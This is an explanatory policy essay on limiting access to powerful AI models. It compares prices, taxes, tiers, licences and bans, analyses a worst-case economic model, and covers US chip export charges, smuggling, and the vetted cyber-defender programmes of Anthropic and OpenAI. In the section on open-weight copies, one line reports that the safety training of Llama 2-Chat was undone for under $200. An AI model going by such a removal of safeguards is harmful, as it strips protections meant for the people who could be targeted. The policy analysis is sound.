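# Incentives or mandates: how to limit access to powerful AI systems

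## What separates an incentive from a mandate in access to AI?

Access to an AI system means having both permission and the practical ability to use it, through a company's service or by holding a copy. Almost anyone can have access to most systems, but a few systems can do serious damage in some hands and a great deal of good in others, so somebody has to decide who can use them. One way to limit access is through incentives, such as prices, taxes, liability for damage, levels of access that users apply for, and schemes that AI developers join by choice. These change what people gain or lose but leave the choice to them. The other way is a mandate, a legally binding rule on who may use or release a system, such as a ban, a quota or compulsory approval.

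In software security, defenders and attackers find a flaw through the same steps: they read the code, spot the error and check that it can be exploited. They differ only in whether they then repair the flaw or use it to attack. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider break into a program or disable it. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported the flaw and the maintainers fixed it. A thief with the same model could have found the same flaw and kept it secret.

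Anthropic kept its Mythos model off general sale and gave it to a group of technology and security companies that Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) described as handpicked. Ten months earlier, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had outlined nearly the same situation, in which a developer builds a model that finds complex flaws and gives access first to vetted security researchers and maintainers of free software, rather than withholding it or selling it to everyone.

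### Services, early access and copies

Most users reach a model through a hosted service, where the model runs on the company's computers and users send requests through a chat window or through an API, which accepts requests from other software. Some partners get access earlier or on looser terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes two products built on one underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, has cautious safeguards, while Mythos 5, for a small group, lacks those restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity. Two customers can therefore use the same underlying model and get very different work out of it.

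Other users hold their own copy of a model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers learned in training that turn a request into an answer, and run it at home or on rented machines. A company that hosts its model can watch how people use it, slow down or cut off a suspicious account, repair a safeguard, or withdraw the model altogether. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the company can do none of this to a copy that somebody has downloaded. Safeguards inside the copy can also be removed cheaply. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

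A developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. Sites that host model files can delete them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this as a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but a determined one needs only a single copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. A company can control access to a hosted model through per-use prices, tiers or revocable permissions for as long as it runs the model. With an open-weight model, the main chance to limit access comes before release, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before publication.

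Permission to download a model does not give full access to it, because the hardware needed to run it can be expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. That cost kept out many researchers and presumably some criminals. It was never a dependable barrier, because smaller models derived from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's work already ran on a personal computer.

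### Harm to outsiders and hidden purposes

An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction. Suppose a user pays $200 for a month with a flaw-finding model and uses it to lock a hospital's records, costing the hospital $2 million. The user and the AI company are both content with their deal, but the hospital had no part in it. To negotiate a private settlement of the kind the economist Ronald Coase analysed, the hospital would need to know whom to approach. Externalities can also be good. For example, a volunteer who repairs widely used free software protects people who will never hear of the repair. Developers feel some of the bad effects through lawsuits or lost reputation, but the *International AI Safety Report* judges that they currently bear only part of the potential cost.

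Limiting access to AI is hard partly because a user's purpose is private information, meaning something one party knows or believes that the other cannot observe. The user knows whether they plan to repair a system or hold it for ransom, while the company sees a name, a payment and a series of requests. Similarly, a regulator lacks the developer's test results and doesn't know what the developer thinks they mean.

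Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, models a regulator who sets a schedule of payments for a good whose use affects others, and proves that no such schedule can sort people by the effect they report having. Each person contributes too little to the total to care about their own effect, so they report whatever gets them the best terms. If honest users of a flaw-finding tool paid less, every user would claim to be honest.

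Willingness to pay, the most a user would pay for access, is easier to learn about because purchases reveal it. A bank that expects a model to save it $1 million in security audits would pay up to $1 million, and a student perhaps $20. Kang assumes that the regulator knows how willingness to pay varies across the population and the average effect on outsiders, but not which people cause those effects.

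Whether a fee keeps out harmful users depends on selection, the relation between how much users value access and how much harm they cause with it. If ransomware gangs expect to earn more from a model that finds software flaws than hospitals expect to save by using it, the most harmful users will be the most willing to pay. If most would-be attackers are bored amateurs, the users most willing to pay will mainly be defenders, and even a modest fee will reduce the number of attackers. Both cases are plausible, and they may hold for different models.

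Screening separates types of user that a seller cannot readily tell apart, either by running checks or by offering terms. A check can be as simple as asking for a passport and an employer's letter, while terms work by making the wrong people prefer to stay out. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies the idea to developers. A regulator charges a fee to enter the market and ties what a developer can then earn to evidence about its model. It sets the amounts so that a developer whose model falls short does better by not entering, and it need not know in advance which developers those are.

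### Who decides, and by what means

Environmental regulators have faced a similar choice for decades. The EPA (2024), the US environmental agency, distinguishes prescriptive regulation from market-based approaches. Prescriptive regulation, such as permits and bans, sets how much each plant may emit or what equipment it must use. Market-based approaches, such as taxes and tradable allowances, give polluters a reason to cut emissions and let them choose how far to go. The agency also notes that the categories overlap and that governments often combine them.

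Policies that limit access to AI differ in who decides whether a particular person uses a particular model, whether that is the user, the developer or the state. They also differ in the means they use, which can be a price, an eligibility rule (a condition that a user or developer must meet) or a quantity limit (a ceiling on how much anyone may use or sell).

| Instrument | Who sets the terms | Who decides on access | Means |
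|---|---|---|---|
| Usage price | Developer | User | Price |
| Tax on use | State | User | Price |
| Liability for harm | State, through its courts | Developer | Price, due only after harm |
| Access tier | Developer | User applies, developer admits | Eligibility rule, often with a price and a quantity limit |
| Voluntary scheme | Developers, sometimes with the state | Developer, by joining or not | Any of the three |
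| Licence | State | State | Eligibility rule |
| Nationality rule | State | State | Eligibility rule |
| Ban | State | State | Quantity limit of zero |

Price instruments differ in who collects the money and when. Anthropic set a price for Mythos Preview of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produces, which participants would pay after using up their free credits. A Pigouvian tax would add a charge equal to the harm that the use does to others. In the hospital example, that charge is $2 million for the attacker and nothing for the volunteer, but a tax collector who cannot tell them apart has to charge both the same. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that taxes can steer firms away from harmful activity without the need to settle contested technical definitions of AI, but that firms may simply treat the tax as a fee and carry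 on.

Liability also puts a price on releasing a system, but an uncertain one. A developer that sees a 1 per cent chance of paying for $100 million of damage faces an expected cost of $1 million, which it can compare with the profit from a wider release. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* treats liability as both a response to harm, since it compensates victims, and a form of prevention, since the threat of paying changes conduct beforehand.

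A ban is the extreme case of a quantity limit. The EPA, which has banned most uses of chlorofluorocarbons, says bans may be useful where the best amount of pollution is zero or close to it. Tradable caps fall between incentives and mandates because the state fixes the total and trading sets the price. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes market incentives of this sort for AI, but to make it cheaper and less wasteful rather than to keep it from criminals. A tradable cap would limit the total amount of use without determining who gets the permits.

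Licences and nationality rules both restrict who is eligible, but an applicant who is refused a licence can still earn one by training staff or improving security, whereas hardly anyone can change nationality in order to use a model. Before the US restrictions of 2026, nationality rules mostly concerned computing power. For example, the Institute for Law & AI describes American efforts to make cloud companies notify the government when foreign customers use more than a set amount of it.

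A mandate on one party can also leave another free. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, advocates of regulating the uses of AI want developers to be free to experiment, while advocates of regulating models want users to be free to apply them as they see fit. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the large companies themselves, partly because technical definitions of a dangerous model become outdated so quickly. For example, a 2024 California bill would have covered models based on how much computing went into training them. In September 2024, the same month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many leading models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

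### Two instruments that fit neither label

An access tier is a level of access with its own entry conditions and blocked uses. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) works as an incentive in that nobody has to apply, and a security team that fails to get in can still use the company's ordinary models. But the company controls admission. It decides what counts as proof, and it accepts only organisations into the upper two of its three tiers, with at most 75 approved users each in the middle tier and 25 in the top tier. It reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government, and it may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants need a paid plan, but unlike a seller who serves anyone willing to pay the market price, the company can turn away a customer who offers much more.

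The conditions of a tier may therefore look just like those of a licence, but the two differ in whose authority backs them. Toh and Jain consider three candidates for assigning systems to tiers. Developers are quick, but nobody independent verifies their decisions. Regulators have authority, but they are slow and use coarse categories. Toh and Jain prefer the third, an independent evaluation body such as a national AI safety institute. If the law required every developer to follow that body's tiers, the scheme would be a mandate, even if every entry condition stayed the same.

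Voluntary schemes raise the opposite difficulty, because the choice may be less free than it looks. The EPA notes that prescriptive regulation is almost always available as a "backstop" if other approaches fall short. Suppose that joining a scheme costs a developer $2 million, and that the developer believes refusing would raise the chance of a binding rule from 5 to 15 per cent. If the rule would cost it $100 million, refusing adds an expected cost of $10 million, so the prospect of a law is enough to make the developer join. A government can also offer benefits, such as a tax credit, a public contract or protection from lawsuits. A scheme is an incentive in the full sense if a developer that declines merely forgoes a benefit, but it is voluntary in little more than form if declining is likely to lead to a mandate.

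### What counts as a better limit

Instruments should be compared on the same measures, because one can do well on some and poorly on others. The most obvious measures are how much useful access an instrument keeps and how much harm it prevents, and they need to be considered together. A total ban on flaw-finding models would stop all lawful sales that are prone to misuse, but also all lawful repair work that uses the models. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that shutting out every defender can leave organisations steadily more exposed, since attackers may steal a model, build one or use an open-weight model just behind the best. The timing of a limit also affects how much harm it prevents. The Institute for Law & AI argues that prevention is most valuable where harm is fast or irreversible, as with an attack on a power grid, but that it requires predicting the harm and risks being too broad.

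Incentives and mandates also differ in how much information regulators need. The EPA reports that environmental economists generally favour market-based policies partly because regulators can know less when each firm knows its own costs and acts on them. This advantage applies only partly to AI. Users know what access is worth to them, but somebody still has to estimate the harm to set a tax equal to it.

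The costs of enforcement depend heavily on whether anyone can observe a breach. A regulator can see fairly easily whether a developer submitted a model for review, but it is much harder to see whether the developer's internal practices match its promises. The Institute for Law & AI says that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, which is a reason to spend on detection before raising fines.

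The last measure is fairness between users. Solaiman and colleagues observe that high running costs can deter malicious users but also exclude legitimate users with less money. Eligibility rules exclude different people. Requiring professional certificates favours established security firms, and a nationality rule shuts out foreign defenders however careful they are. A volunteer who maintains critical free software may well be unable to afford the running costs and also lack the required certificate.

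## Can a price keep harmful users out?

A price admits the users who would pay the most, so it keeps harmful users out only if they would pay less than everyone else. Kang works out the best policy for a regulator who doesn't know whether attackers would outbid defenders.

In Kang's model, many people each buy some amount of a good, and every unit they use harms others. The regulator knows the pattern of demand and the average harm per unit, but not whether keen buyers cause more of the harm than reluctant ones. The regulator can choose any schedule of payments, including discounts, surcharges and an infinite price beyond a certain amount, which works as a ban on buying more. Martin Weitzman's better-known 1974 comparison of prices and quantities allowed only a single fixed price or quantity.

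### Why no menu of prices reveals who is harmful

Suppose an AI company sells a small plan, a large plan and a discounted plan for people who say they are defenders. Each user picks the amount of use, q, that maximises u(q, θ) − T(q), where u is their benefit, θ is the strength of their demand and T(q) is what they pay. The harm they do per request does not appear here, because their share of the total harm is too small to affect their choice. A defender and an attacker with the same demand will therefore choose the same plan.

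Kang's Lemma 1 extends this to every possible price schedule. If neither a keen user nor a less keen one would rather have the other's plan, adding the two conditions together shows that the keen user must get at least as much use as the other. Use must therefore rise with demand or stay level, and it cannot depend on harm. This holds even if people know how harmful they are, since they would have no reason to reveal it. The regulator can decide how steeply use rises with demand, but no price schedule will give a keen defender a lot of use and an equally keen attacker only a little.

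### When a ceiling beats a tax

Kang's regulator judges each schedule by its worst case, the lowest total welfare possible given what the regulator knows. Total welfare is users' benefits minus the cost of supply and the harm to others. Kang describes this as a game against an opponent called Nature. The regulator picks a schedule, and Nature then sets how much harm each user causes, choosing the most damaging arrangement that keeps the average harm fixed.

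For example, suppose a model has 100 users, of whom 99 make 10 requests a month and one makes 1,000. Suppose also that the harm per request, averaged over users, is $1. If every user's requests are equally harmful, the 1,990 requests do $1,990 of harm a month. If only the heavy user is harmful, each of that user's requests must do $100 of harm to keep the average at $1, and the total is $100,000.

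A ceiling of 100 requests cuts this worst case to $10,000 and doesn't affect the other 99 users. A tax that led those 99 to make eight requests instead of ten would cost them something without changing the worst case. In general, the worst-case harm equals the number of users, times the average harm rate, times the largest amount that anyone uses. The regulator controls only the last of these.

This is the reasoning behind Theorem 1′, which covers a regulator who doesn't know how harm relates to demand. The best policy is a ceiling on how much each person can buy, with no tax or other interference below it. The regulator lowers the ceiling until the benefit that capped users would lose from a further cut of one unit, averaged over the whole population, equals the average harm per unit. Kang mentions an existing limit of this kind, a US act that restricts how much pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy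 that can be made into methamphetamine, one person may buy in a month.

Theorem 2′ covers a regulator who knows whether keener users tend to be more or less harmful. If they tend to be more harmful, the worst-case pattern of harm is still possible, so the same ceiling is still best. If they tend to be less harmful, the harm can no longer be concentrated among the heaviest users, and the worst case is that it is spread evenly. In the example, every request then does $1 of harm, and the best policy is a Pigouvian tax equal to the average harm, or $1 per request. The regulator needs to know only the average harm to set this tax, but would also need to know demand to choose the right ceiling.

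A tax set at the average harm is therefore the safest choice only if there is reason to think that the users who most want access are less dangerous than the rest. For a model that finds software flaws, this would require evidence that most attackers have only a casual interest in using it.

### What the worst case assumes

A regulator who plans for the worst case ignores how likely it is. One who thought there was a 95 per cent chance that attackers were casual would make the same plan as one who thought it was 5 per cent, as long as neither could rule out the alternative. This cautious rule suits irreversible harms better than small, frequent ones.

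The ceiling also depends on one person's potential harm having no limit. Kang shows that, for goods that benefit others, the best policy becomes a two-rate subsidy once the regulator knows the largest possible benefit per unit. For harmful goods, the same calculation gives a low tax on units up to a threshold and a high tax, set at the largest possible harm, on units beyond it. As the largest possible harm grows, the high rate deters everyone from buying past the threshold, so the tax works as a ceiling.

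Two further assumptions in the model matter for AI. The first is that harm rises in proportion to use, but an attacker who needs only 20 requests to find one serious flaw can do most of the damage while staying under a ceiling of 100. The second is that the regulator can add up each person's use, but someone who opens ten accounts can make ten times as many requests if the regulator can't link the accounts.

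A regulator with better data could do better than either simple policy. Kang cites a 1973 finding by Peter Diamond that the best uniform tax depends on the harm done by the people who would cut back in response, not on the average harm across all users. A tax that only harmless people respond to does no good, however much harm the others cause. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2002 that a tax whose rate varies with the amount used can outperform a quantity limit if the regulator knows enough to design it. Researchers have found the necessary detail in a few markets. For example, a few cars produce a large share of all car emissions, and 8 per cent of American drinkers account for 51 per cent of the drinks.

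An AI company could collect similar data by comparing the spending of customers it suspended for attacks with that of other customers. The comparison would miss attackers the company never caught, who may also be the best funded.

### A thousand users

A price is easier to compare with other limits when access is all or nothing. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model that finds flaws in software. Of these, 990 are defenders, who value access at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. The other 10 are attackers, who would each do $500,000 of harm if they got access. This example ignores the cost of running the model and any gains to the attackers. With open access, the defenders gain $4.95 million and the attackers do $5 million of harm, for a net loss of $50,000.

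The average harm is $5,000 per user, so Kang's theorem gives a tax of that amount if users who value access more are less harmful. The payments don't affect the total, because they only move money from users to the state. The 495 defenders who value access at less than $5,000 leave. The other 495 value it at $7,500 on average, or about $3.71 million altogether. If the attackers value access at $1,000, they all leave too, and the total is about +$3.71 million. If they value it at $50,000, they all pay, and the total is about −$1.29 million. That is much worse than charging nothing, because the tax has driven out only defenders.

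| Policy | Total if attackers value access at $1,000 | Total if attackers value access at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | −$0.05 million | −$0.05 million |
| Fee just over $1,000 | +$4.90 million | −$0.10 million |
| Tax of $5,000 | +$3.71 million | −$1.29 million |
| Check that passes 90% of defenders and 10% of attackers | +$3.96 million | +$3.96 million |
| No access | $0 | $0 |

A regulator who knew the attackers would pay at most $1,000 could charge slightly more and preserve nearly all of the defenders' benefit. If the attackers would pay up to $50,000, no fee can help, because a fee high enough to stop them would be five times the most any defender would pay.

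If Kang's regulator doesn't know which case holds, it would reason that all $5 million of harm might remain as long as anyone has access. A fee would drive away defenders for no guaranteed benefit, so the choice is between open access and none, and closing access comes out $50,000 ahead. This result depends on leaving out the attackers' gains. Kang's measure of welfare counts everyone's benefits, and ten attackers gaining $50,000 each would make open access the better choice.

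Suppose the company replaces the tax with a check that passes 90 per cent of defenders and 10 per cent of attackers, regardless of what they would pay. It admits 891 defenders, who gain $4.455 million, and on average one attacker, who does $500,000 of harm. The net benefit is about $3.96 million in both cases. The check does better than the $5,000 tax even when the attackers are unwilling to pay much, but worse than a fee set with exact knowledge of what they would pay.

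The check does so well because it gives the company information that Kang's regulator lacks. In Kang's model, payments depend only on how much a person uses, and anyone can freely claim to be harmless. A check relies on evidence that a defender can produce more easily than an attacker can, such as an employer's confirmation. It helps only because defenders pass more often than attackers. A check that passed 90 per cent of both groups would yield −$45,000, the same as turning away a tenth of applicants at random. The rates in the example are invented, and real checks may do much worse.

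Even with a good check, closing access is better once each attacker who gets through does more than about $4.46 million of harm, because the total harm then exceeds what defenders gain. With open access, the threshold is $495,000. The check raises it ninefold because defenders are nine times as likely as attackers to pass. If each attacker could cause a $1 billion blackout, the check would have to stop all but about 1 in 2,200 attackers to be better than no access.

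### A charge on chips for China

Since 2025, the US government has charged for some sales of advanced AI chips to China that it had previously blocked. Chips affect access because developers need them to train models and users need them to run their own copies. American officials fear that the chips will help China's military but cannot easily see how a Chinese buyer will use them.

US restrictions on chip exports to China began in October 2022. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that Washington tightened them a year later to cover chips that companies such as Nvidia, the main American exporter, had designed to fall just below the limits. In August 2025 the government reportedly agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December, President Trump approved sales of the H200, a more powerful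 Nvidia chip, for a 25 per cent share. He kept the ban on the newer Blackwell chips, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*.

Legally, the 25 per cent charge is a tariff on imports into the United States. The January 2026 proclamation that created it, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation exempts chips for many American uses, including data centres, research and startups, and rules out the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

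A US import tariff can reach chips made in Taiwan for Chinese customers because the government requires them to pass through the United States for testing. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* notes that people had questioned whether the White House could legally take a cut of sales to China, and that a tariff was less likely to face the same scrutiny. The tariff proclamation does not tie the 25 per cent rate to an estimate of harm from Chinese use. Its stated aims are to encourage American manufacturing and reduce dependence on imports, so the tariff is not intended as a Pigouvian tax, although it could still deter some buyers.

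The charge also did not replace the need for a licence, which depends on a quantity limit and eligibility rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. To qualify for that review, an exporter must certify that its shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must confirm what the chips can do.

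### Did the charge or the licence review sort the buyers?

The charge separates Chinese use from American use, since chips that stay in the United States for the listed purposes are exempt. But it treats all Chinese buyers alike. A video-streaming company and a supplier to the army face the same 25 per cent charge, and whichever gains more from the chips is more likely to pay it.

Congressional records give some idea of how much demand remained after the charge. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Asking for a licence costs little, so 3.4 million probably overstates what buyers would have bought. The figures also exclude any buyers the charge may have put off before anyone applied on their behalf.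 Still, with the charge already public, the review cut the requested total by about three quarters.

The review also treated buyers differently. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, while Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they asked for. So the review, not the charge, determined which Chinese companies could buy chips and how many.

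It is less clear that the review sorted the companies by harm. More than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies now on the Pentagon's list of firms it links to the Chinese military. Tencent had been on that list since January 2025 and still got its full 150,000. The Pentagon briefly listed the other three in February 2026 but did not formally relist them until June, after the approvals. A wish to limit the total number of chips could explain Alibaba's cut as easily as a judgement about its military ties.

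There are other reasons to doubt that the review was strict. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official in charge pressed staff to speed up approvals. Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also gave feedback on the proposed licence conditions through Nvidia, according to a committee summary of testimony described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of their changes. In October 2026 a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s despite being on an American export blacklist. The Commerce Department defends its licensing and says the January rule added significant national security requirements, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI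 Chips To China*.

The Chinese government then restricted the chips further. By May 2026, about ten companies had American clearance, but none had received any chips. In August, Beijing let in some H200s for ByteDance and Tencent but required most of each company's American allowance to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Beijing wants its technology companies to buy Chinese processors, so its reasons had little to do with the harm that worried Washington.

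Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it was no longer shipping licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers, but gave no reason. It had sold them $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Because both governments and the seller restricted supply, the volume of sales is very weak evidence of how many buyers the 25 per cent charge deterred.

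### What smuggling shows

Some buyers avoid both the charge and the review by getting smuggled chips. On December 8, 2025, the day Trump opened H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, including H200s. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes how the smugglers used front buyers and relabelled the chips with a made-up brand. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China.

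Estimates of total smuggling are much less certain than these cases. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* summarises Bloomberg reporting that US officials believe China has obtained more than 115,000 restricted chips through smuggling. The research group Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly more than half. Investigators can document far less from trade records. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the nonprofit C4ADS traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, though C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied there was evidence of smuggling, but told the Senate on December 3, 2026 that computers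 containing the company's chips were being smuggled.

Smuggling is profitable because some excluded buyers will pay enough to cover the smugglers' costs and risks. A higher charge on legal sales would probably not deter those buyers. If they are also the most dangerous ones, Kang's theorem favours a ceiling over a tax. But many may be ordinary technology companies that want Blackwell chips, which they cannot legally import at any price. The available figures do not separate these companies from dangerous buyers, or show whether smuggling fell after legal H200 sales began.

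The cases do show that checking buyers is hard when the seller profits from each sale. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they will use the machines and to allow inspections. But GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that the checks often fall to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance. Nvidia says that by the summer of 2025 it had blocklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under investigation for diverting chips to China. Shipping records show that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed in roughly the next eight months. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

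Chinese companies could also avoid the charge legally by renting chips in other countries. They could use a chip in a Malaysian data centre without importing it, so the data centre's owner paid no tariff for serving them. A think tank estimated that this remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

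In November 2026 the US government responded by extending the licence requirement to advanced chips sent to any data centre abroad that the supplier knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, roughly 570 of the most powerful chips eligible for case-by-case sale to China. The rule also requires licences for all shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Data centres that already lease significant capacity to Chinese clients have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those clients.

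## Do identity checks and access tiers sort users better than prices?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (Fortune, 2026). Anyone could buy Fable, but only organisations that Anthropic had vetted could buy Mythos, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Because the prices were the same, only the vetting separated the two groups of customers.

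Because Anthropic split the model in two, it has to check only a few customers closely. When Fable's safeguards catch a risky request, a model from the company's Opus line answers instead. In early data, at least 95 per cent of sessions involved no such switch, so most customers had little reason to want Mythos. Anthropic admitted, however, that it would block some harmless requests at first. It has since cut its prices, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 and $40, about two-thirds less than those for Mythos Preview in April. A company that relied on high prices to keep attackers out could not have made that cut safely.

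In the thousand-user example, a check that let through nine in ten defenders and one in ten attackers did better than a $5,000 tax. Whether real checks sort users that well depends on what evidence they require and how easily an attacker can fake it.

### How OpenAI verifies defenders

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company's automated monitors, which look for signs of an attack, can also interrupt honest security work. Members of the programme prove who they are and get fewer interruptions in return.

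Individuals go through an identity check that includes a government ID and the kind of know-your-customer checks that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations had a separate route at first. OpenAI worked with a limited number of them on its more permissive models, and other security teams could ask for an invitation.

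In April, OpenAI set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about their work. Users in the highest tiers got access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model trained to refuse fewer security requests. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that OpenAI may limit such models for customers with zero data retention, meaning it keeps no record of what they ask. OpenAI is most cautious about customers who reach a model through another company's platform, where it may not see who is using the model or why.

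OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access in place by May. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 had the standard safeguards. Verified defenders used the same model with looser safeguards, so they could analyse malware or test a repair but still could not use it to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for simulated attacks on systems that a team had permission to test, and OpenAI offered it only to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

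### Whom Anthropic let into Project Glasswing

Anthropic picked most of the first users of Mythos Preview. It gave them access through Project Glasswing, which started in April 2026 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected the partners to use the model for defence and to share what they learned as far as they could. It also gave them up to $100 million in credits, so access was free at first and limited only by Anthropic's choice of users.

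In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

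Choosing partners this way directs access to where a repair protects the most outsiders. No price schedule in Kang's model can do this, but Anthropic can, because it can estimate how many people depend on an operating system or a water company without taking the applicant's word for it. This approach also leaves out nearly everyone else, and Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

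### What the partners found

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software, which many other programs depend on. More than 33,000 of all these flaws have so far been rated high or critical in severity.

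According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the count comes from a survey that produced only 33 reports, and the organisations classified their findings in different ways. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater because most partners are missing from the data. That estimate may be too high if the partners that answered had the most to report.

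Finding a flaw protects people only if someone then repairs it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches released so far, or about 7 per cent of the flaws found. The real share is probably higher, since fewer than half the organisations said how many flaws they had patched. Still, Anthropic (2026) wrote on October 8 that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

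The figures are good evidence that the restricted programme preserved a lot of useful access, but much weaker evidence of how much harm it prevented. Measuring that would require estimating what attackers would have done if Mythos had been on general sale, and how many of the same flaws the partners would have found with public models.

### The three tiers of October 2026

Project Glasswing served organisations with critical software, while a separate programme loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a single programme with three tiers.

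| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | What applicants must show | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, a description of their security work, basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Also simulated attacks, with permission, and writing the tools for them | Organisations | Also a record of security testing, background checks, devices the organisation controls | Two weeks |
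| Specialized Access | Also such attacks on power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | Organisations | Also authority to test these systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow | None |

To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must document the company's security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a scheme that has for at least a year paid outsiders who report flaws. The team must also confirm that somebody with authority over each system approves each test in advance. Its members need professional certificates, published work or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

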